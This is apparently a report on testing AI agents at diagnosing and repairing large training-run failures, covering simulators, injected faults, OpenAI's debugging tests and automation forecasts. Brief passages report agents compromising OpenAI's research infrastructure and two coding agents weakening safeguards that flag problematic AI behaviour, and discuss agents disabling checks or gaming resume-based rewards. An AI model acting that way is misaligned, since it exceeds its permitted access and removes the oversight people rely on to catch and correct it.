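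| vTrain | Step times for six settings on Huawei's Ascend chips | 1.9% |
| Calculon | The same six settings | 8.9% |

The good result for ASTRA-sim comes from *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026), and the two bad ones come from SimAI's developers, who had a competing product. Message size probably explains much of the difference, because small messages depend more on delays that ASTRA-sim simplified. In *ASTRA-sim 3.0* (2026), Won, Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that the previous version treated a transfer between GPUs as a single event and ignored the signals that GPUs exchange to coordinate it. The new version simulates transfers in pieces of about 128 bytes, but the paper's case studies use a generic GPU rather than a real product. ByteDance reports the figure for its own simulator in *Charon* (2026).

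Few of these comparisons reach the size of a frontier run. *A Survey of End-to-End Modeling for Distributed DNN Training* (2025) describes validation at scale as a key weakness of simulators, since most developers check them on a few nodes or against published results.

A simulator can also predict total time well but get the details wrong. Dong and colleagues found that vTrain's estimates of exposed communication had an error of 136% on a scale where 200% is the maximum, which corresponds to an estimate about five times too high. vTrain would still work well for an agent choosing between settings by total time, but an agent using it to diagnose a slow job could wrongly blame the network. Calculon's memory estimates ruled out seven of 20 settings that had fitted in memory on the real machines, so an agent using it might never try the best one.

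Simulators are best suited to testing design decisions. Alibaba, for example, used SimAI to decide how fast a network its servers needed. Raising the bandwidth from 200 to 400 gigabits per second made simulated training 19% faster with H100s but only 6% faster with H20s, which compute more slowly. Alibaba therefore gave the H20s the slower network. An evaluator could give an agent the same simulator and budget and ask for a recommendation. *Enabling AI Network Cross-Layer Design and Operations with Arcadia* (2026) describes Meta's simulator for similar decisions about whole clusters.

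Simulators are much less useful for testing diagnosis, because they contain only the faults that someone has programmed into them. The SimAI paper lists faults in training as future work. Phantora doesn't carry out the model's arithmetic, so its GPU memory holds meaningless values and its users have to turn off gradient clipping in Megatron. Phantora therefore can't reproduce a loss spike or a bug that depends on the value of the loss.

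*SPARe* (2026) uses another kind of simulator, which jumps from one event to the next and models failures, checkpoints and restarts over a long run. An agent could use one to choose a checkpoint interval or the number of spare nodes, and see the results of a simulated month without waiting a month. The agent would have nothing to diagnose, though, because the examiner sets how often each failure occurs.

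### Many processes on one machine

Some distributed bugs that require many ranks can be reproduced without GPUs. An examiner can start 16 processes on an ordinary server, give each one a tiny model and let them exchange gradients through a CPU communication library. If one rank skips a collective, the job hangs just as it would on a cluster. The agent can inspect the processes, read the code, fix the bug and run the job again. Because the processes compute a real loss, the test can also include bugs that depend on its value.

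Simulating a cluster on CPUs works well for studying mismatched collectives, wrong random seeds, checkpoints that don't load and data that two ranks both read. It also works for some of the software that coordinates a job, as Meta showed when it simulated 100,000 ranks. But the simulation doesn't run NCCL or the GPU kernels, so it can't reproduce their bugs, and tools that read NCCL's records won't work.

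Timing is unreliable because the processes compete for the same processor. A bug that depends on the order of two events may disappear or become more common. Phantora, which also runs many ranks on one server, avoids part of this problem by counting the processor time each rank uses instead of wall-clock time. Memory can also run out. In one Phantora test where each rank loaded its own copy of a model with 7 billion parameters, 256 GB was enough for only nine ranks. When the ranks shared one copy, 64 ranks fitted in less than 64 GB.

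### Replayed telemetry

With replay, the examiner records the telemetry of a real failure and lets the agent query it as if the failure were happening now. The database has to hide telemetry from after the current moment in the replay, and that moment should advance while the agent works. Replay needs no GPUs and can include failures from clusters of any size. OpenRCA tests agents on online services in a similar way, but time does not advance while the agent works.

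An agent can inspect a replayed failure, but its actions don't change anything. Test items taken from logbooks have the same weakness. The examiner can prepare answers to a few likely requests, such as a network test on each node, but the agent may request a useful test that nobody ran.

The recording may also lack the measurement needed to diagnose a failure. Lablup didn't record the speed of each training step on its 504 GPUs, so its operators noticed slow nodes only when they compared one job with another. An agent with the same data couldn't do much better. Public collections have similar gaps. Dong and colleagues list AcmeTrace, which has scheduler logs, resource measurements and failures from real language-model jobs but describes whole jobs rather than individual ranks.

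Replay works better for choosing a parallelism strategy, because someone can measure many of the options in advance. Dong and colleagues released measurements of 348 settings for 23 combinations of model and text length. An agent could propose a setting and receive its measured step time from this data. However, each combination has only 15 settings on average, so a program could try them all.

### Faults injected into a small cluster

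Fault injection on real GPUs lets the agent act and see what happens. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, used it on four nodes with 32 H200s to test a recovery system for reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained works as an agent inside containers (isolated software environments). They injected faults in three ways:

- They replaced Python functions in the running program with versions that raise an error.
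- They placed a small library between the program and the GPU software, which returned genuine CUDA or NCCL error codes or made memory requests fail.
- They killed containers at random, with a probability of 1% at each step.

Belayer restarted a failed process in about one second, compared with tens of seconds for an ordinary restart. To check that containers also recovered correctly, Zhou and colleagues scheduled 600 failures at random times and compared the final files and memory with those of a fault-free run. In all 593 cases where the failure occurred while a container was working, the container ended in exactly the right state. An examiner could use the same comparison to score an agent's repair, since a job can restart and still produce incorrect results.

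In the experiments, the model being trained misdiagnosed an injected fault. When an artificial out-of-memory error appeared in its container, the model treated it as part of the programming task and changed its next action, so it didn't find the real bug. The chance of encountering such a fault grows with the number of steps. A fault probability of 0.5% per step affected 9% of attempts, as expected if an attempt had about 19 steps.

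Some real failures cannot be reproduced on a small cluster. Zhou and colleagues tried to reproduce 17 reported bugs in SGLang, a program for running language models, and succeeded with eight. Some of the other nine needed a larger cluster or particular hardware.

Injected crashes also tend to be too easy to diagnose, because an error code identifies the component that failed. Wan and colleagues describe hangs, fluctuating speed and training that drifts off course among the many production failures that give no clear signal. Meta's 1,500 injected hangs were closer to these failures, but Meta used them to test a fixed program, not an agent.

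### Reproducible bugs from TrainCheck

Researchers who build bug detectors need realistic bugs, which an examiner can reuse. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied 88 silent training errors, which make the model worse without stopping the job. They reproduced 20 of these errors to test their detector, TrainCheck.

TrainCheck learns rules that hold in correct training programs, such as tutorials, and checks whether a new job breaks them. One rule is that copies of a weight on different GPUs must stay equal. If a weight is 0.500 on every GPU before an update, then 0.498 on one GPU and 0.497 on the others afterwards, the rule is broken even though the loss may look normal. According to the University of Michigan (2025), TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 errors within one training step, while existing methods detected two. It also found six unknown bugs in popular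 training libraries.

BLOOM's training had an error of this kind. The model's weights drifted apart across GPUs while the loss curve looked healthy, and the checkpoints became invalid. Jiang and colleagues report that the team needed ten days to notice and another four to find and fix the cause. Ten days on 384 GPUs is about 92,000 GPU-hours, or $184,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. BloombergGPT had a simpler bug, which an examiner could reproduce on a single GPU. Its training applied weight decay (a small pull of each weight towards zero at every step) to all parameters, including some that it should have skipped.

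These bugs make good test items because the cause and the correct fix are known. The examiner can give the agent the faulty program, tell it only that the model is worse than expected, and then check whether the repaired program obeys the rule that the bug broke. TrainCheck is a natural baseline for detecting the error, although its alert doesn't necessarily identify the faulty line. Many of the original bug reports are public, so the examiner should plant the same mistake in different code.

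### Which failures can be tested where

| Failure | Simulator | Many processes on one machine | Replay | Small cluster with injected faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow parallelism strategy | Yes | No, timing is unrealistic | Only for measured settings | Yes, at that size |
| Mismatched collectives | Rarely | Yes | Diagnosis only | Yes |
| Crashed node | Recovery settings only | Killed processes only | Diagnosis only | Yes |
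| Slow GPU or network link | Only if programmed | No | Diagnosis only | Yes |
| Silent software bug | No | Often | Only if the right data was recorded | Yes |
| Silent data corruption | No | Artificial bit flips | Only if the right data was recorded | Artificial bit flips, or a known bad GPU |
| Loss spike | No | Tiny models only | Diagnosis only | Small models only |
| Overload that begins at many nodes | Only if programmed | Some coordination software | Diagnosis only | No |

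Replay is the only substitute that covers the real form of every failure in the table, but for most of them it can test only the diagnosis.

### A worked example with a slow network card

A test on a small cluster could use a slow network link as the fault. In this example, a model with 8 billion parameters trains on two nodes, A and B, with eight GPUs each. Each node holds a full copy of the model, sharded over its GPUs. Each GPU has its own network card, and after the backward pass it sums its share of the gradients with that of the same-numbered GPU in the other node.

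The gradients take 16 GB in a 2-byte format, so each GPU's share is 2 GB. A network card that carries 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second needs 40 milliseconds for the exchange. If the rest of the step takes 960 milliseconds, a healthy step takes one second.

The examiner now forces the connection between card 5 and the rest of node A to run at the speed of an older standard, about 16 GB per second. The exchange takes 125 milliseconds for that pair of GPUs. The other seven pairs finish on time, but they then have to wait for the slow pair when they gather weights at the start of the next step:

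| Measurement | GPUs A5 and B5 | The other 14 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient sum | 125 ms | 40 ms |
| Extra wait when gathering weights | None | 85 ms |
| Whole step | 1,085 ms | 1,085 ms |

An agent that looks only for long waits will suspect the links inside the nodes, where most GPUs lose time. The gradient sums show which pair of cards is affected, but not which end is faulty. To find out, the agent can test card A5 with B4 and card A4 with B5. Only the test that includes A5 will be slow. An agent that thinks to check could also read the speed of each card's connection to its server.

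The agent gets the job's logs and source code, a metrics database, a shell on both nodes and a healthy spare node. It may run network tests, pause the job, replace a node and restart from a checkpoint. Software outside its control blocks changes to the model, the batch and the saved checkpoints. A score out of ten could then consist of:

- three points for naming card A5, or one for naming only the pair
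- two points for a test that shows which end is slow
- three points for bringing the step time back to within 1% of one second, over 100 steps
- two points for doing all this within 30 minutes

An agent that replaces one of the two nodes at random will fix the job half the time, so the score must also reward the diagnosis. The examiner should change the position of the bad card between versions, and include versions where the data loader is slow or nothing is wrong. The examiner should also test a short program that compares gradient sums, because an agent that can't beat it adds little. Five attempts at each of 20 versions, on 24 GPUs including the spare, would cost $4,800 in GPU time if each attempt lasted an hour.

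The fault should also resemble one that has happened. In ByteDance's list of failures on clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, reproduced by Lablup, 6.6% are slowed connections of this type, called PCIe downgrades. Lablup adds that they raise no error code from the GPU driver and appear only as lost bandwidth. The injected fault should therefore leave the driver's log empty and the job running. The 8.5% slowdown is mild compared with those in a study Lablup cites, where 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow components and finished about 35% late on average.

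A list of failures doesn't show what the telemetry looked like during them. For a stricter check, engineers could try to tell recordings of real downgrades from injected ones without being told which is which. If they reliably succeed, for instance because every injected fault reaches full strength within a second, an agent could learn to use the same clue.

The job still has only 16 network cards to check, whereas a large run has thousands. To make the search realistic, the examiner could fill the database with recorded telemetry from hundreds of healthy nodes, but the agent couldn't run tests on those nodes.

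### Whether the results carry over

To show that a substitute predicts performance on a large cluster, evaluators would have to test the same agents on both, with the same types of fault. Running eight agents on 20 one-hour tasks each would cost about $330,000 on 1,024 GPUs. The evidence would still be limited, because with only eight agents, the correlation between the two rankings would have to reach about 0.74 before chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time.

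Dong and colleagues made this kind of comparison for parallelism settings, measuring the same settings on eight Ascend chips and eight NVIDIA V100s for two small models. The speed rankings on the two machines had correlations of 0.72 and 0.66. The fastest setting on the Ascend chips was also the fastest on the GPUs for one model, but for the other it was 6.9% slower than the GPUs' best setting. For both models, the three fastest settings on the Ascend chips included the best one for the GPUs. A substitute machine can therefore help shortlist settings even when it doesn't identify the fastest one. Both machines were small, however, so the comparison doesn't show whether this holds at larger scale.

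None of these studies ran the same agents on both a substitute and a large cluster, but agents have worked with substitutes. AMD's tuning agent used projected speeds, ComputeWise replays recorded training runs, and Shi and colleagues' agent diagnosed one simulated slow GPU.

A laboratory with a large run could collect better evidence, using almost no GPU time, by letting an agent read the telemetry from every real failure, without permission to act, and comparing its diagnosis with the cause engineers later confirm. At Llama 3's rate of nearly eight unexpected interruptions a day, collecting 100 cases would take about 13 days, though many would be routine hardware faults that fixed rules already handle.

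## OpenAI's measurements of agents on its own training work

OpenAI has published two kinds of evidence about how agents handle problems in its own training work. One is OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a private test of problems that had delayed the company's projects. The other is a record of how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. The results seem to conflict, because GPT-5.5 reportedly scored 1.7% on the test, while in the autumn of 2026 agents succeeded without help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems.

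### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

In earlier system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, OpenAI described the test as 20 internal research and engineering problems. Each had delayed a major project by at least a day, and some had affected large training runs. Typical symptoms were an unexpected drop in performance or a strange training metric, and the cause could be a subtle bug in the code. The model got a container with the code and the files saved from the run, and had to explain the failure. The score was the share of problems it solved on the first attempt.

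A single pass through 20 problems can only give a multiple of 5%, so 1.7% must be an average over several passes. One success in 60 attempts would give 1.7%.

OpenAI dropped the test in July 2026, so neither GPT-5.6 nor GPT-6 Astra has a score. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a review found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test's conditions, which made the results hard to interpret. Problems based on old incidents can easily have this flaw. For example, if the engineers found a fault by rerunning the job on other machines, the saved files may not contain the evidence needed to identify it.

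OpenAI doesn't give the number of faulty problems, but they are unlikely to explain the whole of GPT-5.5's failure. Even if only five of the 20 were solvable, its score on those five would have been

1.7% × 20/5 = 6.8%.

The result therefore supports the narrow conclusion that GPT-5.5 could almost never explain a problem of this kind from the saved files alone. It is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which are much stronger.

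### The tests that replaced it

OpenAI now uses five other tests to judge how far its models could speed up AI research:

| Test | Task | Hardware for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments | Not given |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast kernels for OpenAI's own chips | OpenAI's chips, number not given |
| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small language model | One H100 |
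| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small base model within five hours | One H100 |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 data-science problems, mostly from competitions | GPUs, number not given |

The debugging test is the most similar to OpenAI-Proof Q&A. Each bug originally took experienced researchers hours to days. The test also includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover misbehaving models or badly built training environments without being told what to look for.

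OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of 41 bugs. With so few bugs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 63% to 88%. OpenAI says the score is below its indicative threshold for High capability, the second-highest level in its risk framework.

The earlier score of 1.7% and the later score of 78% aren't directly comparable because they come from different problems. The old test accepted only problems that had delayed a major project by at least a day, while the new one could include a bug that took a researcher three hours. OpenAI also removed the flaw that had made some of the old problems unsolvable. Results within the new test are better evidence of progress: GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5, and Astra did better than Sol.

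OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of growing research ability, partly because many of these tasks require searching through a lot of information but don't require new infrastructure. That is a good reason to use the test as a warning, but it also makes a high score weaker evidence that an agent could build the software for a large run.

The NanoGPT test has a clearer limit. Its score is the fraction of the original training time that the agent removes:

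score = (original time − new time) / original time.

The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model 3.6 times as fast as the original program. Astra does better than Sol on this test, but OpenAI warns in both system cards that the test doesn't demonstrate the ability to "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs".

OpenAI also retired a coding test, Monorepo-Bench, because models had nearly saturated it. Replacing tests so often makes it harder to track progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

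### Agents in daily research work

Researchers keep bringing new problems, so the company's record of daily work doesn't run out of hard ones in this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents by type of work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, that category had grown, and technical help and the monitoring of runs had also increased noticeably. High-level planning was still a very small share.

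OpenAI's staff say that agents are especially good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions to spend the time improving its systems. The number of new posts also fell in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel to which the questions moved.

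This is good evidence that agents now answer many questions that used to go to specialists. It doesn't show how difficult those questions were. If agents handle common mistakes, such as a wrong path or a missing permission, attendance could fall sharply while the specialists still get nearly all the unusual failures. Better documentation or more reliable tools could also have reduced the number of questions.

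A second report with the same main title followed on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

| Tasks | Period in 2026 | Success without help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
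| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a trained model, either for users or to generate the text that reinforcement learning needs. Like training code, it often has to split a model over several GPUs and use fast kernels. The 25% may therefore be a better guide than the 79% to how well agents would write new training infrastructure. The low rate is also consistent with how often agent-written kernels fail in complete models.

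### How OpenAI counts a success

For the September report, an automated classifier, itself an agent, judged whether each task had succeeded and how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI excluded the cases where the classifier was uncertain. It also omitted chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain cases can change the measured success rate considerably. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, of which 50 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 30 have no clear outcome. The reported success rate is 50 out of 70, or 71%. The true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, depending on how the other 30 turned out. Diagnoses are especially likely to be uncertain, because a job often starts working again before anyone has confirmed why it stopped.

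The classifier can also be wrong about the cases it does judge. If it mislabelled 10% of successes and 10% of failures, a reported 79% would correspond to a true rate of 86%, and a reported 25% to a true rate of 19%. Equal error rates like these would make the gap between monitoring and serving code look smaller than it is. But errors could also be more common in one type of work, since a monitoring agent that overlooks a problem may seem to have succeeded, whereas a program crash is easy to see.

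The choice of tasks matters even more. Researchers decide what to delegate, and they probably keep back work that they expect an agent to get wrong. Suppose that agents always succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers delegate one easy task for every four hard ones, the success rate is

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%.

If they later delegate three easy tasks for every two hard ones, it is

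0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%.

This invented example reproduces almost the whole rise from March to October with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives both stronger models and better choices about what to delegate as possible explanations for the rise. The debugging test shows that the agents did get better, but the record doesn't show how much of the rise came from that improvement and how much from changes in delegation.

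OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and more complex tasks over time. If tasks within each time band also became harder, the figures understate the improvement.

Human help is another complication. In the six months before the September report, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was also true in March, when agents succeeded unaided in 13% of these tasks, their total success rate, with or without help, was more than 26%. The comparison is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the reports.

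A one-sentence intervention may contain the hardest part of the work. In DDBench, short debugging notes raised agents' scores considerably, and a researcher who tells an agent to look at the data loader gives similar help. The November figures are more useful for judging whether agents can work on their own, because they count only tasks that needed no help.

OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. But people interviewed for the same report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". An agent can save a researcher hours of routine work and still choose the wrong experiment when the cause of a failure is unknown. The Rundown AI points out that Anthropic's figure for its own research work measures something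 different, the share of tasks that its model leads under supervision, so it can't be used to check OpenAI's.

### What a 79% success rate can hide

Most training runs are healthy most of the time, so an agent can often be right by reporting that nothing is wrong. Suppose that two agents each monitor 100 runs, of which 80 are healthy and 20 have a real problem:

| | Healthy runs judged correctly | Problems found | Success rate |
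|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 76 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 79% |
| Agent B | 60 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 79% |

Agent A misses 17 of the 20 problems, while Agent B misses only one but raises 20 false alarms. A might be preferable for a small experiment because it wastes less of the researcher's time. B is far better for a run on 16,384 GPUs, because a false alarm may take an engineer ten minutes to check, while an hour of useless training costs about $33,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

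Problems that an agent misses are also the failures a classifier is least likely to detect. When Anthropic's model missed errors in a software release, the task would have looked like a success until people learned something was wrong.

The 79% success rate should also be compared with what ordinary software can do. The K2-Horizon team could detect loss spikes with a short formula, and ByteDance's fixed rules check machines every few seconds. An agent improves on these checks if it notices a problem nobody has written a rule for, or recognizes that an alarm has a harmless explanation. A success rate that includes every routine check doesn't show how often agents do either.

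The runs that agents monitored in August may also have been unusual. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. On 7 August it moved work with Astra to more secure environments, and the computing power assigned to models of that class fell by another 59% in the following week. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the figure probably combines the work of more than one model.

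### Noticing a problem and explaining it

Much of the apparent conflict between 79% and 1.7% comes from the difference between the tasks. A monitoring agent has to notice that something is wrong, and it can succeed without finding the cause. In OpenAI-Proof Q&A, engineers had already noticed the problem, and the model had to find out why it happened.

AMD's slow 24-node job shows the difference between monitoring and diagnosis. A simple threshold could have caught the drop in speed, but explaining it meant linking it to retransmitted packets on four of the nodes. An agent that reported the drop but blamed a slow disk would have got the diagnosis wrong.

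The obvious explanation can also be wrong. When badly shuffled data made Marin's training loss jump, any good monitor would have raised an alarm, but the alarm alone would have looked like another sign of instability.

Monitoring is easier when engineers already know which problems to look for, because they can tell the agent which readings matter, how large a change is worrying and whom to alert. They can't write such instructions for a new kind of bug. For example, a monitor that watched for errors and loss spikes would have missed SmolLM3's repeated random seeds.

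The two samples are also biased in opposite directions on difficulty. OpenAI chose the test problems because its own teams had been unable to solve them for at least a day, whereas researchers delegate tasks that they think an agent can handle. If one delegated task in 500 were as hard as the test problems, failing all such tasks would lower an agent's success rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Agents can therefore score lower on the test and still be useful every day.

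Astra scored 78% on the debugging test, which required it to explain the bugs as well as detect them. This suggests that current agents can diagnose many problems in research experiments that take a skilled person hours to work out. The record of daily work does not include a separate success rate for diagnosing failed or slow runs, which would be the most useful number for comparison.

### Work on many nodes

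These figures don't show how large the runs were. A "training run" at OpenAI can be a small experiment or the main run of a new model, and small experiments are far more common. If an agent monitors 99 experiments on eight GPUs each and one run on 16,384 GPUs, and fails only on the large run, its success rate is 99%, even though that run uses 95% of the GPUs.

OpenAI-Proof Q&A included problems from large training runs, but the model received only code and saved files. Even for a failure on thousands of GPUs, it didn't have to test a suspect node, start a smaller job or decide how long to leave the cluster idle. Two of the newer tests give the agent a single GPU. The debugging test may include bugs from distributed jobs, but OpenAI doesn't publish a separate score for them, and its descriptions don't mention faulty hardware.

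The published success rates also don't measure speed. An agent that takes three hours to find the right cause succeeds at a research task, but three hours is far too long when a large cluster is idle.

The figures also don't show who acts on the agent's findings. OpenAI wrote in September that people still decide which results to pursue and whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Success at monitoring may therefore mean only that the agent alerted the right person, not that it chose between waiting and rolling back.

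Letting agents act would add a risk that success rates don't measure, because a task can count as finished even if the agent has switched off a check that another run depends on. An agent needs access to infrastructure to repair it, and OpenAI had already restricted access after the events of July. According to EconoTimes, the company reported another incident on 20 October, in which two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

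OpenAI could answer several of these questions from records it probably already has. For monitoring, it could report what share of real problems agents found, how many false alarms they raised and how much time passed before each alert, grouped by the number of GPUs in the run. For diagnosis, it could count only cases in which engineers later confirmed the cause. Even a few dozen confirmed cases from runs on more than 1,000 GPUs would reveal more about multi-node work than another point on the overall success rate.

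## Whether training infrastructure work will be automated early or late

OpenAI's agents already succeed at most of the run-monitoring tasks that researchers give them. The rest of training infrastructure work could follow within a year or two, or it could be among the last parts of AI research to be automated. "Early" here means before most other research work, such as choosing what to study, and "automated" means that agents do the work without an engineer approving each step. Most people who have taken a position argue about AI research as a whole, so their views apply only partly to infrastructure.

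### The case for early automation

Training infrastructure work suits language models because logs, stack traces, settings and source code are all text, and throughput and uptime are easy to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. Software can check the speed of a training job just as easily. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, the result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

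Laboratories also have private records to train agents on. ByteDance's figures imply about 55,000 incidents in three months. Engineers can write down much of what they learn from such incidents, as AMD did in its runbooks.

Downtime is expensive, too, though ordinary software has already removed much of it. Llama 3's training run lost less than 130 hours, so at $2 per GPU-hour, perfect recovery would have saved at most $4.3 million. Larger clusters could save more. If a cluster of 100,000 GPUs loses 20% of its output to failures, as Salpekar and colleagues' estimate implies, that wastes about $350 million a year. Much of this is restart time. Diagnosing faults faster wouldn't shorten it, but an agent could help write software that restarts runs faster.

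The most confident forecasts come from extrapolating trends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees no clear bottleneck. He quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who expects Anthropic's model Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In that case, agents would take over infrastructure work soon, even if it were the last part of AI research and development to be automated.

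### The case for late automation

Frontier runs are few, and they often use new machines and new code. An agent can learn about broken network cards from thousands of incidents, but those incidents provide little evidence about whether to change the optimizer at step 200,000. Training an agent to make such choices would also be expensive. The earlier estimate for comparing five responses to one loss spike was 683,000 GPU-hours, or about $1.4 million, so a thousand such examples would cost about $1.4 billion.

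Agents don't always learn much from routine incidents either. In ByteDance's largest jobs, a plain restart resolved 23% of failures without anyone needing to find the cause. If a laboratory rewarded an agent whenever training resumed, the agent would learn to restart first and might never learn to diagnose failures.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls monitoring large training runs "particularly tricky" because it involves rules of thumb and interventions made on the spot. The paper says that AI could help but that data on its effectiveness is limited, and it doesn't predict when agents might take over this work.

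Finally, a laboratory may refuse to let even a capable agent act, because a bad change to a live run can waste days of cluster time, and an agent with enough access to repair the infrastructure can also damage it.

### How quickly agents are improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Results were somewhat weaker on costlier tasks, and the models' judgment was weaker where they had no fast feedback. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America adds that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

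Tuning a job's throughput is much like the tasks on which models improve fastest. Deciding whether to wait out a loss spike is closer to the judgment tasks. It is still less open-ended than designing an evaluation, because one of the available choices would cost the least, even if it is too expensive to find out which.

Time horizons have so far grown faster than at least one careful forecast predicted. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that other ways of handling the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The time horizons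 themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from benchmark scores with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. The projection was that the best model on 1 September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure from Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compares the same models, the gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold. Naam also discusses the objection that nobody could have completed some of the real tasks, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

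Even an 80% success rate is a low standard for a large run. An agent that correctly handled 80% of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions would have mishandled 84 of them, and one that correctly handled 99% would have mishandled four.

Long-range forecasts for AI research as a whole differ by years. METR's *Notes* include a simple model by Thomas Kwa from February 2026 that predicts 99% automation in about 2032, roughly five years later than Todd's date. However, Kwa made the prediction before much of this year's progress.

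### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic's estimate of how much of its AI R&D work Claude leads is the closest thing to a direct measurement of automation. The estimate was 26% for August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude did this work under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share, along with the company's oversight of agents and its use of computing power.

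A straight line through the two figures reaches 90% in late 2027, and an S-shaped curve reaches it in February 2027. But neither date is specific to infrastructure. If work on large runs makes up 5% of Anthropic's research, Claude could lead 95% of the research without leading any work on large runs.

METR staff also worked inside Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When METR included other developers' models, the estimated speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times.

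An overall speedup of 1.9x is weak evidence about infrastructure, because agents could have sped up about half of the work enormously and left the other half untouched. METR's finding about training itself is more relevant. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

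The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was because the information could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material includes details of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether large training runs are one of them. Bot Mutiny notes that METR also gives no acceleration figures for separate stages of training.

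Companies' own assessments warrant some caution. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its models could not automate research, partly because its sample was too small. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

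### When to let an agent act

Whether a laboratory should require approval depends on how long approval takes and what a mistake costs. Suppose that a job has stopped and an agent proposes an action that is right with probability p. Waiting for an engineer's approval takes a time D. A wrong action wastes a time L before someone corrects it. If the engineer would catch every mistake, letting the agent act alone is cheaper on average when

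(1 − p) × L < D, or p > 1 − D/L.

With some plausible values for L, the agent needs the following accuracy:

| Action | Time lost to a mistake | Accuracy needed if approval takes 15 minutes | Accuracy needed if approval takes 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a node and restart | 30 minutes | 50% | Any |
| Roll back 1,000 steps of 10 seconds | 2.8 hours | 91% | Any |
| Change the optimizer during a run | 2 days | 99.5% | 94% |

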